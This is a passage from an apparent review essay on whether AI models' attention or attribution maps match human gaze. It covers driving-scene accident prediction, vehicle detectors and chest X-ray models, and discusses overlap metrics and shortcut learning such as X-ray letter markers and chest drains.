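The drivers improved much more than the models as the event approached; the models improved only a little. The drivers probably scored low early on because they almost always answered "no accident" before anything had gone wrong. This explanation fits Ryu and Wallraven's finding that the later improvement came from the accident videos.

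Ryu and Wallraven published the study in March 2026, but all five models came out in the first half of 2025, and the two commercial ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, are small versions built for speed. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. The study's findings on how attention relates to accuracy are more useful.

The drivers also agreed more with each other in later clips. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, rose from 0.125 in the earliest clips to 0.766 in the latest. For the models, the researchers calculated kappa across the six wordings of the prompt, and it stayed below 0.3 throughout. In the last clips, a model's agreement across prompt wordings was therefore lower than the drivers' agreement with each other.

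Ryu and Wallraven also tried to direct the models' attention, either by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as an instruction to pay special attention to the vehicle, or by altering the video to highlight where drivers had looked. If the drivers did better mainly because they looked in the right places, showing the models those places should have closed much of the gap.

Altering the video hardly helped. In the last clips, InternVL-3 went from 0.56 to 0.59, while Gemini and o4-mini both slipped from 0.62 to 0.60. Across all the clips, the altered video improved the open models by around 4% and the commercial ones by less than 1%. The extra sentence helped more, improving the open models by about 7% and the commercial ones by about 6.5%. So the models seem to have lacked something other than the location of the important parts, much as a driver who makes a looked-but-failed-to-see error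 looks at a hazard and still misses it. I would not put too much weight on this, because the altered videos may have looked strange to models trained on ordinary ones.

### Ranking the parts of a road scene

To compare attention directly, Ryu and Wallraven used Input × Gradient to make attribution maps for the open models. This method multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. The maps are sparse and speckled, so the researchers compared them with gaze by region rather than pixel by pixel. They used software to divide each frame into seven kinds of region: road and other flat surfaces, people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs, buildings and other structures, vegetation, and sky. For each kind, they added up the map's values inside the region, divided by the region's area, and ranked the seven results. They also ranked the regions in the drivers'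 gaze maps.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It goes through every pair of regions and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (*C*) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (*D*):

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Seven regions give 21 pairs to compare. The score is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose drivers rank vehicles first, people second, vegetation sixth and sky last. A model that swaps only vehicles and people orders 20 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so it scores (20 − 1) / 21, or about 0.90. A model that swaps only vegetation and sky gets the same score, although only the first model's mistake could matter to a pedestrian.

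InternVL-3 overlapped less with the drivers than the drivers did with each other, and the difference stayed about the same across the five time windows. The drivers' lead in accuracy, however, grew from almost nothing to more than 0.3 over the same period. Neither kind of guidance visibly changed the overlap, even though the extra sentence made the models more accurate.

Ryu and Wallraven argue that models match human attention when it is stable and diverge from it when it shifts. They base this on four clips picked by InternVL-3's overlap with the drivers: an accident and a safe drive with high overlap, and one of each with low overlap. In the high-overlap pair, the drivers' ranking of the regions stayed much the same over time, and τ ranged from 0.62 to 0.95. In the low-overlap pair, the drivers turned their attention to new things such as overpasses and overhead signs, and overlap fell.

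Four clips can suggest this explanation but not test it, especially as the researchers chose them for their overlap. If the pattern holds more widely, the high scores are less impressive than they look. Like the center map in the Princeton study, a fixed list with vehicles at the top and sky at the bottom doesn't use the picture. Yet it would also match drivers whenever they kept to their usual priorities, and would also fail to match them when they noticed an unusual sign.

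The other evidence that the drivers' attention shifted is indirect. Ryu and Wallraven measured how similar the drivers' gaze maps were to each other in each time window. In the accident videos, the average correlation varied between 0.71 and 0.75, a statistically significant change that accounted for about 4% of the variation. In the safe videos it didn't change significantly. But the correlation measures whether drivers looked at the same things, so it could stay the same if they all moved their gaze together.

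The researchers tested whether the models gave better answers when they attended to the same regions as people. They divided the clips into two groups by how accurate the models were and compared τ between the groups. They did this for three kinds of guidance (none, the extra sentence and the altered video) and two kinds of video.

Only one of the six comparisons showed a significant difference. With the extra sentence, τ on safe videos averaged 0.481 for the 208 high-accuracy clips and 0.355 for the 42 low-accuracy clips (p < 0.01). If accuracy and overlap were unrelated in all six conditions, six independent tests would still produce at least one result this strong about 6% of the time. On accident videos, where attention to the right thing should matter most, accuracy and overlap were not significantly related under any kind of guidance.

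Ryu and Wallraven conclude that people and these models use fundamentally different attention strategies. The difference in accuracy is clear, but the low overlap could partly come from errors in the attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues got ambiguous results when they ran scrambling tests on methods of this kind, and they used much smaller models than these.

### Accuracy without overlap in virtual reality

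In an earlier study with Ju, *Seeing What Matters* (2025), Ryu and Wallraven also found that accuracy and overlap moved in opposite directions. They put 71 people in a virtual car heading for a fork in the road. The drivers knew that one branch led off a cliff. As they got close, trees suddenly blocked the safe branch, so they had to decide at once where to go. Another 30 people and several AI models predicted from short clips of these drives which way the driver would turn. Some of the models used only images, and others also used language.

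Both the observers' and the models' predictions improved as the fork approached. The observers were more accurate than the models until the final moments. Meanwhile, the overlap between human and model attention decreased until it was low or zero. People shifted their attention to important parts of the scene before the event, while the models' attention stayed much the same.

One possible explanation is that the car's heading reveals the driver's choice near the end. A model could detect this from the way the whole picture moves, without relying on the trees or the cliff. Whatever the reason, the models became better at the task as they became less like people on this measure, so low overlap isn't a reliable sign of a bad answer.

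### Deletion and insertion tests

These studies compare one map with another. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a more direct test in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*. They treated people's gaze maps as if they were explanations of a model, and changed the image to see whether the model depended on the places where people had looked.

They used two tests. The deletion test starts with the full image and removes the parts with the highest values on the map, a little at a time, while recording the model's confidence. The insertion test starts with a black image and adds the same parts in the same order. If *f* is the model's confidence and the test has *K* steps, the scores are roughly

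deletion = (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> [ f(full image) − f(image without the top k parts) ]

insertion = (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> [ f(top k parts alone) − f(black image) ]

Higher is better for both as written here. Some researchers instead report the confidence remaining in the deletion test, where lower is better.

For example, suppose a model is 0.9 confident that a photograph contains a car. Hiding the three patches that one map ranks highest, one after another, lowers the confidence to 0.5, then 0.2, then 0.1. The drops from 0.9 are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, which average to a deletion score of about 0.63. Another map ranks two patches of sky first and part of the car third. Hiding those in order leaves the confidence at 0.9, 0.9 and then 0.5, for a score of about 0.13. The first map better identifies the patches that the model's confidence depends on.

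The deletion test resembles comprehensiveness and the insertion test resembles sufficiency, so the two can disagree for the reasons Shanklin and colleagues describe. Both tests also produce images unlike any the model was trained on. Liu and colleagues filled deleted areas with random colors, so a model's confidence might fall because of the colors rather than because something important is missing.

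These tests are useful because they work with any map, regardless of its source. A researcher can use a gaze map to find out whether a model needs the regions where people looked, without relying on an attribution map.

### Gaze maps as explanations of a vehicle detector

Liu and colleagues tested image classifiers, which give a single label to a whole image, and object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and label it. They tested the classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, on 144 images of things like lions and umbrellas. The human data came from the experiment by Qi and colleagues, in which people classified images and explained their classifications.

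The researchers trained both detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, on 69,400 driving scenes and tested them on two separate sets of 160. For the human maps, 49 people searched one set for cars, trucks and buses, and 27 people searched the other. They pressed a key when they thought they had found every vehicle, then clicked where they remembered seeing one. Searching still photographs for vehicles is a much narrower task than driving.

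For the classifiers, the attribution maps did better than human gaze on both tests, as expected, because the maps came from the models, whereas the gaze came from people who knew nothing about the models. Gaze from the explanation task did better than gaze from the classification task, which fits the wider exploration that Qi and colleagues observed.

The detectors gave the opposite result. On the insertion test, human gaze was mostly better than the attribution maps at identifying the regions the detectors used. On the deletion test, gaze was also mostly better for YOLOv5s, but two attribution methods seemed to do better than gaze for Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues discount that exception because Faster R-CNN's attribution maps are broken into a grid of fragments, which can distort deletion scores.

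They infer that people and detectors may use similar strategies, and that the attribution methods don't capture those strategies well. The second inference seems right, because the attribution methods often did worse despite having full access to the detectors' workings.

The first part doesn't follow. People searching for vehicles look at vehicles, so deleting the places where they looked will remove a good part of each car. That would hurt any competent detector, whether it relies on wheels, windshields, outlines or the shadow under the car. To find out whether a detector follows an AND rule or an OR rule, a researcher would have to hide parts such as the wheels and the windshield separately.

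It would help to compare gaze with a map that fills in the outline of every vehicle but doesn't show where on the vehicle people looked. If that map did as well as gaze, the result would show only that people and detectors both use vehicles to find vehicles. If gaze did better, people and detectors would probably favor some of the same parts of the vehicle.

A detector has to output the vehicle's location, while a classifier only has to output a label. A classifier can get "umbrella" right from a rainy street, and nothing in its training forces it to rely on the umbrella. So the contrast between the two results may come from the tasks rather than from any greater similarity between people and detectors.

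The maps' texture may also matter. Liu and colleagues blurred the gaze maps by about one degree of visual angle, so deleting their brightest parts removes whole patches, whereas many attribution maps for detectors consist of small specks.

Some evidence for this comes from another part of their study, where they built an attribution method with eight adjustable numbers and tuned those numbers to make its maps resemble human gaze. The numbers control things like how much to blur the map and how much weight to give negative values. When they tested the parts separately, blurring produced nearly all the improvement on the insertion test:

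| Attribution map | YOLOv5s: correlation with gaze | YOLOv5s: insertion | Faster R-CNN: correlation with gaze | Faster R-CNN: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.54 | 0.056 |
| Blurring only | 0.67 | 0.081 | 0.64 | 0.132 |
| All parts | 0.69 | 0.084 | 0.72 | 0.129 |

The amount of blur was tuned to match gaze, but a blur contains no information about which parts of a car people look at. For Faster R-CNN, the full method matched gaze much better than blurring alone did, but it scored slightly lower on insertion. A map can therefore become both more human-like and more faithful for a reason that has little to do with strategy.

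The method is still useful. It adjusts how researchers draw the map without changing the detector, and the adjusted maps also scored well on 5,000 photographs from a different collection, with objects such as chairs, books and bottles. Tuning the classifiers' maps towards human gaze made them look more human but usually slightly less faithful to the classifiers.

Liu and colleagues also checked, image by image, whether more human-like attribution maps were more faithful. If people and detectors shared a strategy, maps closer to human gaze should usually do better on the faithfulness tests.

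| Detector | Correlation with insertion score | Correlation with deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.09 | −0.04 |

Both insertion correlations are statistically significant, but squaring them shows that similarity to gaze accounts for only about 3% of the variation in insertion scores for YOLOv5s and less than 1% for Faster R-CNN. The deletion correlations are indistinguishable from zero. Knowing which of two attribution maps for the same image more closely resembles human gaze is therefore almost no help in choosing between them.

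### Focused viewers and boxed objects

Two related studies, by overlapping groups of researchers, compared YOLOv5s with people more closely. *Humans vs. AI in Detecting Vehicles and Humans in Driving Scenarios* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some people searched driving scenes in a focused way and others explored more widely. The focused viewers did better, and YOLOv5s was more similar to them than to the explorers. The model also detected vehicles as well as human experts did, even when the vehicle was partly hidden or the image was poor.

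The model was much worse than people at detecting pedestrians and riders, and its overlap with human attention was low for these targets. Yang and colleagues attribute the low overlap to a human bias towards things that mattered in evolution, such as other people. They also report that higher overlap went with better detection and suggest using human attention to guide the design of AI.

But detection failures could cause low overlap, rather than low overlap causing failures. When a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no detection for an attribution map to explain, so the map will tend to be dark where people looked. The same reasoning could explain why YOLOv5s resembled the focused viewers, since people who look straight at the vehicles and at little else will produce maps that cover mostly vehicles. It may also explain why overlap was related to accuracy here but mostly wasn't in accident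 prediction. A detector outputs the locations of objects, while predicting an accident requires judging what those objects will do next.

In *Demystify Deep-learning AI for Object Detection using Human Attention Data*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used human gaze to investigate what different parts of YOLOv5s do. Its early layers, called the backbone, extract features from the image, and later layers, called the neck, combine features at different scales. The researchers made attribution maps from both parts and correlated them with the gaze of people doing different tasks. All participants who viewed the driving scenes had driving licenses.

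| Images | What people were doing | Backbone | Neck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | Detecting objects | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Everyday scenes | Viewing passively | 0.208 | 0.192 |
| Everyday scenes | Explaining a detection | 0.276 | 0.292 |
| Driving scenes | Detecting vehicles | 0.456 | 0.459 |
| Driving scenes | Detecting people | 0.392 | 0.406 |
| Driving scenes | Explaining a vehicle | 0.521 | 0.579 |
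| Driving scenes | Explaining a person | 0.516 | 0.595 |

On everyday scenes, the neck matched the gaze of people detecting objects better than the backbone did, but the backbone was slightly better at matching the gaze of people viewing passively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neck holds features that help identify objects and the backbone holds features that merely stand out.

Comparing several human tasks and several parts of one model is a sensible way to use overlap, because it avoids some of the problems with a single score. A general tendency to look at the center, for example, should raise both columns. But the main difference was 0.064, and for detection in driving scenes it shrank to 0.003 for vehicles and 0.014 for people, neither of which was statistically significant.

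The highest correlations in the table come from people explaining objects in driving scenes. The researchers drew a box around one object and asked people to explain why it was, say, a car. They compared people's gaze with an attribution map for that object. Both maps therefore had to center on the same part of the image, however the person or the model processed it. All these comparisons also exclude images where YOLOv5s failed. In the driving scenes, 86 of the 160 vehicle images and 68 of the 160 images of people remained.

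Driving requires responding to other vehicles as well as detecting them. A model that learns by copying drivers can base its responses on the wrong cue, a problem called causal confusion.

### Three phases of a driver's gaze

A gaze map usually adds up everything a person looked at during a trial, so it may combine looks that served different purposes. In February 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research published a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that separates these looks. According to 环球网's *最新研究:清华AIR团队揭示人类与智驾算法视觉注意力的本质差异* (2026), a Chinese news report, expert and novice drivers did three tasks: detecting hazards, recognizing what the scene allowed them to do, and spotting anomalies.

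OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI consulting, describes the three phases in *From Vision to Action*, its summary of the study. Drivers first scan the scene to get the gist. Then they examine the details that matter for the task. Finally, they reevaluate, comparing objects before settling on an answer.

The team compared each phase with the attention of driving algorithms, and then gave the algorithms human attention from each phase as an extra input. Two of the algorithms, UniAD and VAD, plan a car's path. OwnYourAI gives these results, which need some caution because they are second-hand:

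| Human attention added | UniAD: path error | UniAD: collisions | VAD: path error | VAD: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 m | 0.29% | 0.72 m | 0.22% |
| Scanning | 0.88 m | 0.36% | 0.71 m | 0.23% |
| Examining | 0.82 m | 0.26% | 0.62 m | 0.19% |
| Reevaluating | 0.92 m | 0.30% | 0.73 m | 0.27% |

Attention from the examining phase reduced collision rate and path error for both algorithms. The reductions in collision rate are small, and some could be due to chance, but the reductions in path error look more substantial.

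The examining phase was also where the algorithms' attention matched people's least. If that is right, it is a serious problem for ordinary overlap scores, because an algorithm could score well on a gaze map of the whole trial by matching the scanning phase while missing the looks that mattered most for driving. Further training on the driving tasks lowered the algorithms' overlap with people's gaze in the scanning and reevaluating phases and left it about the same in the examining phase.

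The team drew the broader conclusion that driving algorithms lack "semantic saliency extraction capability", according to Internet Info Agency (2026). This means the algorithms are bad at working out which parts of a scene are important because of their meaning. The Chinese report adds that the essential difference between people and algorithms is in understanding rather than location.

But the team gave the algorithms only a map of locations. The improvement shows that the algorithms hadn't learned which locations to prioritize and could use that information when given it. It doesn't show that they then understood those locations as a driver would.

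The benefit also depended on the task. Human attention didn't help DriveLM, a vision-language model that answers questions about driving. With attention from the examining phase, its overall score fell from 0.606 to 0.600. But a model that describes individual objects in a scene improved a lot, from 120.3 to 139.3 on a measure of how well its descriptions match human ones. The team's explanation is that large models have already learned to reason about driving in general but are still weak at connecting words to particular objects. This fits Ryu and Wallraven's finding that highlighting where drivers looked barely helped Gemini and o4-mini predict accidents.

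### Asking GPT-4o where people would look

Attribution methods such as Input × Gradient need access to a model's internal workings, which companies don't provide for most commercial models. An alternative is to ask the model for an attention map. Wang and Vallejo did this in June 2026 with GPT-4o, then two years old, and found an average correlation of 0.52 between its maps and the gaze of ten students.

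The prompt asked for "a population-averaged fixation density map", so the result is a prediction of where people look. A driving instructor who knows that learners tend to stare at the car in front can predict a learner's gaze quite accurately while watching the mirrors herself. Her prediction shows how well she knows learners, not where she is looking or how she would decide to brake.

Wang and Vallejo supplied some knowledge of human gaze in their prompt. They told GPT-4o to give high weights to things such as faces, people, vehicles, hazards, animals and readable text, and low weights to empty sky, blank walls and plain road. They also told it to spread its points over all the meaningful areas. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the researchers' knowledge, with GPT-4o contributing mainly the ability to find faces and vehicles in a picture.

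Wang and Vallejo conclude that GPT-4o can identify regions of potential risk that broadly correspond to where people look. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because the students weren't looking for risks. The researchers had told them they would later pick the images they liked most and least. They didn't ask GPT-4o to assess danger either, although their prompt listed hazards. A parked car and a car about to hit somebody would both have qualified as priority regions. Wang and Vallejo acknowledge that testing for a bias towards risk would require neutral and risky versions of the same scene.

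A good forecast of human gaze could still be useful, because a car could use it to warn a driver who hasn't looked where she normally would. The forecast only needs to be right about people, regardless of how the car itself uses the image.

The distinction also applies to models that produce both a gaze map and an explanation. *From Scene to Object* (2026), a paper on predicting drivers' gaze, warns that a general vision-language model doing both can predict attention and reason about causes independently unless something explicitly ties its words to places in the image. Such a model might highlight a cyclist, as a driver's gaze would, and then explain that the car should brake for a red light. The highlighting would not be evidence that the cyclist affected the advice.

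Researchers could test what GPT-4o itself uses by asking it a question about the road, such as whether it is safe to turn left, then hiding parts of the image and asking again. If hiding an oncoming car changed the answer and hiding a billboard of the same size didn't, that would be evidence that the model used the car, whether or not people had looked at it. This deletion test needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

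## Radiologists' gaze compared with chest X-ray models

Chest X-rays are in some ways easier to study than road scenes, because nothing moves and the lungs and heart are in roughly the same place every time. But this consistent layout also makes it easy for a model to score well for the wrong reason, since any attention map that covers the lungs will resemble a radiologist's gaze, whatever is wrong with the patient.

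### A lung outline that scores as well as a colleague

Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, ran what they believe was the first quantitative comparison of the two for chest X-rays. Five radiologists read the same 91 X-rays and dictated a report on each while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers made Grad-CAM maps for two versions of an image network that detects 14 labels, such as an enlarged heart or a pneumothorax. One version had attention gates, which are learned masks inside the network that strengthen some parts of the image and weaken others.

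To set the human ceiling, the researchers compared each radiologist's gaze map with the average map of the other four. They also scored a map that contains no information about disease, a filled-in outline of the lungs and the area between them.

| Map compared with radiologists' gaze | Correlation | Shuffled correlation | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.632 | 0.028 | 0.790 | 0.558 |
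| Lung outline | 0.637 | −0.187 | 0.735 | about 0.51 |
| Network without gates | 0.437 | −0.067 | 0.696 | 0.522 |
| Network with gates | 0.343 | 0.029 | 0.678 | 0.529 |

On plain correlation, the lung outline matched the radiologists as well as a colleague did, and much better than either network. The shuffled measures correct for the places where radiologists look on every X-ray. The shuffled correlation does this by subtraction:

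shuffled correlation = r(map, gaze on this X-ray) − r(map, average gaze on all the X-rays)

The network with gates scored 0.029 and a radiologist scored 0.028. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that, after controlling for center bias, attribution maps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does.

That seems too generous. Working backwards from the table gives a radiologist's map a correlation of 0.632 with colleagues' gaze on the same X-ray and about 0.604 with the average gaze map. The network's correlations were 0.343 and about 0.314. The measure subtracts the second correlation from the first, so the radiologist and the network score almost the same, although the radiologist's map matched the gaze nearly twice as well. Random noise would have correlations of about zero, which would put its score only 0.028 below the radiologist's. Because the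 measure barely separates radiologists from noise, it can't show that a network looks where radiologists look.

Shuffled AUC separates the radiologists from the network better. A radiologist scored 0.558 and the network with gates scored 0.529, about half as far above chance (0.5). The network beat chance only on abnormal X-rays, scoring 0.538 on the 74 abnormal images and 0.497 on the 17 normal ones.

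The ranking of the two networks also depended on the measure. Attention gates lowered the plain scores and raised the shuffled ones, while average diagnostic accuracy hardly changed (0.774 without gates, 0.769 with them).

Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each label, so the researchers had to combine 14 maps to compare them with a gaze map. A simple average of all 14 gave the best scores, even though it included diseases the patient didn't have. When they used only the labels that the network judged present, the plain correlation for the network without gates fell from 0.437 to 0.252. The researchers reasonably suggest that this is because radiologists have to look for every abnormality, including the absent ones. The map that best matches a radiologist's gaze therefore combines all 14 labels and doesn't explain any one diagnosis.

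### Several diagnoses in one gaze path

A radiologist's gaze path covers her entire reading of an X-ray. Lee and colleagues, who built GazeX, describe a common checklist that radiologists follow: airways, breathing, circulation, diaphragm, then external and foreign material. Radiologists also compare a suspicious area with the same area in the other lung, and in these datasets they dictate a report as they look. If a radiologist reports a pneumothorax and an enlarged heart, her gaze map includes the time she spent on both. A model's map for pneumothorax will score lower against hers because it leaves out the heart.

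It isn't obvious how to divide a radiologist's gaze path. Pham, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, consider three accounts of what radiologists do. They may search for one finding at a time, look around and report whatever they notice, or scan the whole image briefly before focusing on one disease. The researchers labeled the same recordings in three ways, one for each account. In the labels for the second account, for example, a single fixation can count towards every finding that the radiologist hasn't finished describing.

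Pham and colleagues trained a network to predict which finding each fixation served, and it beat the alternatives under all three labelings. This is useful if one of the labelings is right. But because the network did well with all three, its success doesn't help show which one is right, and the researchers say they can't completely rule any of them out.

Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, asked which fixations to keep when making a separate gaze map for each reported finding. They tested on 987 findings from 398 patients, and a radiologist had drawn an ellipse around each finding. The median reading contained 114 fixations.

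They scored each map against the ellipse using the pointing game and intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the map and the ellipse share divided by the total area they cover together.

| How the map was made | Brightest point inside the finding | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| All fixations, weighted by duration | 40.6% | 0.201 |
| Usual location of the finding, without gaze | 50.4% | 0.274 |
| Fixations near the spoken mention of the finding | 62.1% | 0.277 |
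| Location, timing and words such as "left" combined | 78.9% | 0.355 |
| Learned weights | 82.5% | 0.358 |

The first two rows show a serious problem for studies that compare a full gaze map with a model's map for one disease. The full gaze map peaked in the wrong place most of the time. A map of where the disease usually appears did better, although it used no data from the radiologist reading that X-ray.

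The learned method scores each fixation by how well it fits the finding, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The scores depend on where, when and for how long the radiologist looked, how fast her eyes moved, and what she said about the finding's position. The method does not use the X-ray itself. Training penalizes it by roughly −ln(*w*), where *w* is the total weight on fixations inside the ellipse. The penalty is about 0.51 when 60% of the weight is inside and about 0.11 when 90% is.

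Its advantage over the hand-built combination was small, at 3.5 percentage points in the pointing game (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.3), and was no longer statistically significant when each patient counted equally. The two did not clearly differ in IoU. But the gaze recordings did matter, since accuracy dropped by 28 points when the researchers swapped in recordings from other patients with the same finding in the same described position.

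These maps are a much fairer target for a model's map than the full path, but they reveal less of the radiologist's thinking. The training rewards looks that landed on the disease, so if a radiologist recognized an opacity in the left lung by comparing it with the right, her looks at the right lung will count for little. The resulting map is close to an outline of the disease. A model that matches it has found the disease, but the map leaves out most of the fixations that might have shown how the radiologist decided. Lee, Go and colleagues say that the ellipses test localization rather than what a radiologist was trying to do at each moment. They also left out findings that a radiologist considered and rejected, so their maps contain no information about how radiologists rule out a disease.

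### How GazeX learns from radiologists' eyes

GazeX is a 2-billion-parameter model built on the vision-language model Qwen2-VL. Lee and colleagues trained it on recordings from five radiologists. For each abnormality a radiologist mentioned, the team took the fixations from the preceding 2.5 seconds, clustered nearby ones, and made a short "attention video" that shows the clusters over the X-ray in order.

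GazeX learns to predict the clusters that go with a written finding, to link the videos to the radiologists' findings and reports, and to put the frames of a shuffled video back in order. The last task is unusual because most gaze studies discard order.

Gaze data can teach a model expert habits only if radiologists share some. On the 41 X-rays that all five radiologists had read, their gaze paths correlated at 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, which the researchers reasonably call moderate agreement. The cosine similarity between the radiologists' smoothed attention maps averaged more than 0.90. GazeX reached 0.89 with two of the radiologists, who reached 0.94 with each other.

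Cosine similarity can be high even for very different heatmaps, so the second set of numbers is less impressive than it looks next to the first. Suppose one map gives four patches the values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them the same values in reverse order. The maps' Pearson correlation is −1, but their cosine similarity is still 0.67, because heatmap values are never negative and cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average. Two smooth blobs in the middle of a chest will score much higher. Without a lung outline or an average gaze map for comparison, it is hard to know how much of GazeX's 0.89 comes from responding to the particular patient.

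Lee and colleagues also tested GazeX in a more realistic setting, where it had to generate its own findings. Agreement between the centers of its predicted gaze and the radiologists' was 0.622 horizontally and 0.651 vertically, where 1 is perfect agreement. But this test compared only findings in categories that both GazeX and the radiologist had reported, so a pneumothorax that GazeX missed would not have affected the score.

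The diagnostic results are better evidence that the training helped. Measured against the radiologists' majority view, GazeX missed fewer findings than the Qwen2-VL baseline, and the findings it reported were more often correct. It correctly answered 65.1% of a large set of questions about chest X-rays, the highest score of any model tested. Removing the attention videos or the reordering task caused the largest drops in diagnostic performance.

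So the order in which radiologists look may contain useful information for the model. But the videos may help mainly by showing the model which part of the image each phrase refers to, and ordinary boxes around the findings could do that as well. Training a copy of GazeX on the same videos in random order throughout would help separate these explanations.

### Gaze for fewer than one image in a hundred

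Liu and colleagues, who built CoGaze, used gaze much more sparingly. Their training set had 240,422 chest X-rays, and only 1,711 came with gaze recordings. For each stretch of a radiologist's dictation, CoGaze calculates how similar the words are to each patch of the image and turns these similarities into probabilities. The researchers do the same with the radiologist's gaze during that stretch, keeping only the brightest quarter of the gaze map. The training then penalizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q*:

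JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

This is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that stays finite even when one map is zero somewhere. CoGaze needs no gaze data after this stage of training.

The researchers measured how often CoGaze's written reports contained the right findings, using an F1 score over 14 labels. Adding the gaze penalty to the basic training raised the score from 0.507 to 0.522, a decent gain from so few recordings. Adding disease labels as well raised it to 0.525. Removing the patient's history and symptoms from the full model had a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.499.

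Scores did not rise consistently with more gaze data. A version with all the other training but only 18 gaze recordings scored 0.489, worse than the basic version, which used no gaze data. The researchers give no margins of error for these scores, so some of the differences may be noise. On pneumothorax detection with all the training labels, CoGaze scored 97.4%, the same as AFLoc, an earlier model that didn't train on gaze.

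Liu and colleagues write that CoGaze works by "closely reflecting the radiological reasoning process". Their evidence that it matches radiologists' gaze consists of example images from a validation set with only ten gaze recordings. The gaze penalty also acts on the link between words and image patches, so a classifier that the researchers add later can use those patches in any way, or use others.

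Both projects show that gaze data can improve a chest X-ray model, and GazeX can predict fairly well where a radiologist will look. Neither result is strong evidence that the models reason like experts, because neither team reported its main results separately for patients with and without chest drains.

### Shortcuts outside the lungs

How much a gaze comparison can reveal about a shortcut depends on where it is. For example, a comparison could detect a shortcut used by a set of COVID-19 models from the first year of the pandemic.

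Many early systems for detecting COVID-19 learned from X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive images came from an online collection that drew on figures in scientific papers, and their negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly. The models did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

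Attribution maps showed part of the reason. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the shoulders, and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. Radiologists spend most of their time looking at the lungs and heart, so comparing the maps with their gaze would have flagged a highlighted letter in the corner.

Besides examining the maps, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays and reran the model. The uninfected patient's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the infected patient's fell by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These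 figures come from a few edited images, but the effects are very large.

Even here, comparing the maps with radiologists' gaze would have revealed only some of the problem. The maps also highlighted the heart and the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to assess COVID-19 but do look at in almost every reading. DeGrave and colleagues think these areas mattered because patients were positioned differently. A full gaze map would highlight them too, so the model would score well for highlighting the heart even though it was using the heart to work out where the image came from.

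Some shortcuts have no particular location in an image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one suspicious cue. If a network that responds only to image sharpness can tell positive images from negative ones, sharpness is a possible shortcut. In COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast each distinguished positive images from negative ones. Three datasets assembled by medical professionals passed the same tests. If a model relies on sharpness, its map would probably be brightest around strong edges. In a chest X-ray, many of those edges are ribs and lung borders, where radiologists also look.

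### The chest drain

A harder case is the pneumothorax classifier in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which scored 0.94 on patients with chest drains and 0.77 on patients without them. A radiologist found the problem without a heatmap, by reviewing the classifier's mistakes and noticing that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without drains. The team then labeled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain.

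When the classifier reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time on images with a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition, and 60% of the time on images without one. It was therefore less reliable for untreated patients, who are in more danger. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually benign.

The gap in scores doesn't prove that the classifier used the drain. Doctors may be more likely to put drains in large pneumothoraces, which are easier to see, and the researchers suspected that the labels were more accurate for patients with drains. Later work makes these explanations less likely to fully account for the gap. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that pneumothorax classifiers were consistently more confident when a drain was present, even for patients labeled as having no pneumothorax. The size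 of a pneumothorax can't explain the result in those patients, although a few may have had a small one that the label missed.

A gaze comparison is poorly suited to detecting this shortcut. The drain can lie where a radiologist looks for a pneumothorax, and she will also look at the drain itself because she checks for foreign material and needs to report whether the drain is in the right position. The overlap could be very high even though she was checking the treatment while the model was using it to make the diagnosis.

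Testing the model at a new hospital, which revealed the COVID-19 models' shortcuts, may not help much either. Letters on X-rays differ between hospitals, but doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that relies on drains could still do well. DeGrave and colleagues say of their own models that a shortcut based on a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam could also go undetected there, because a network can recognize both at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones.

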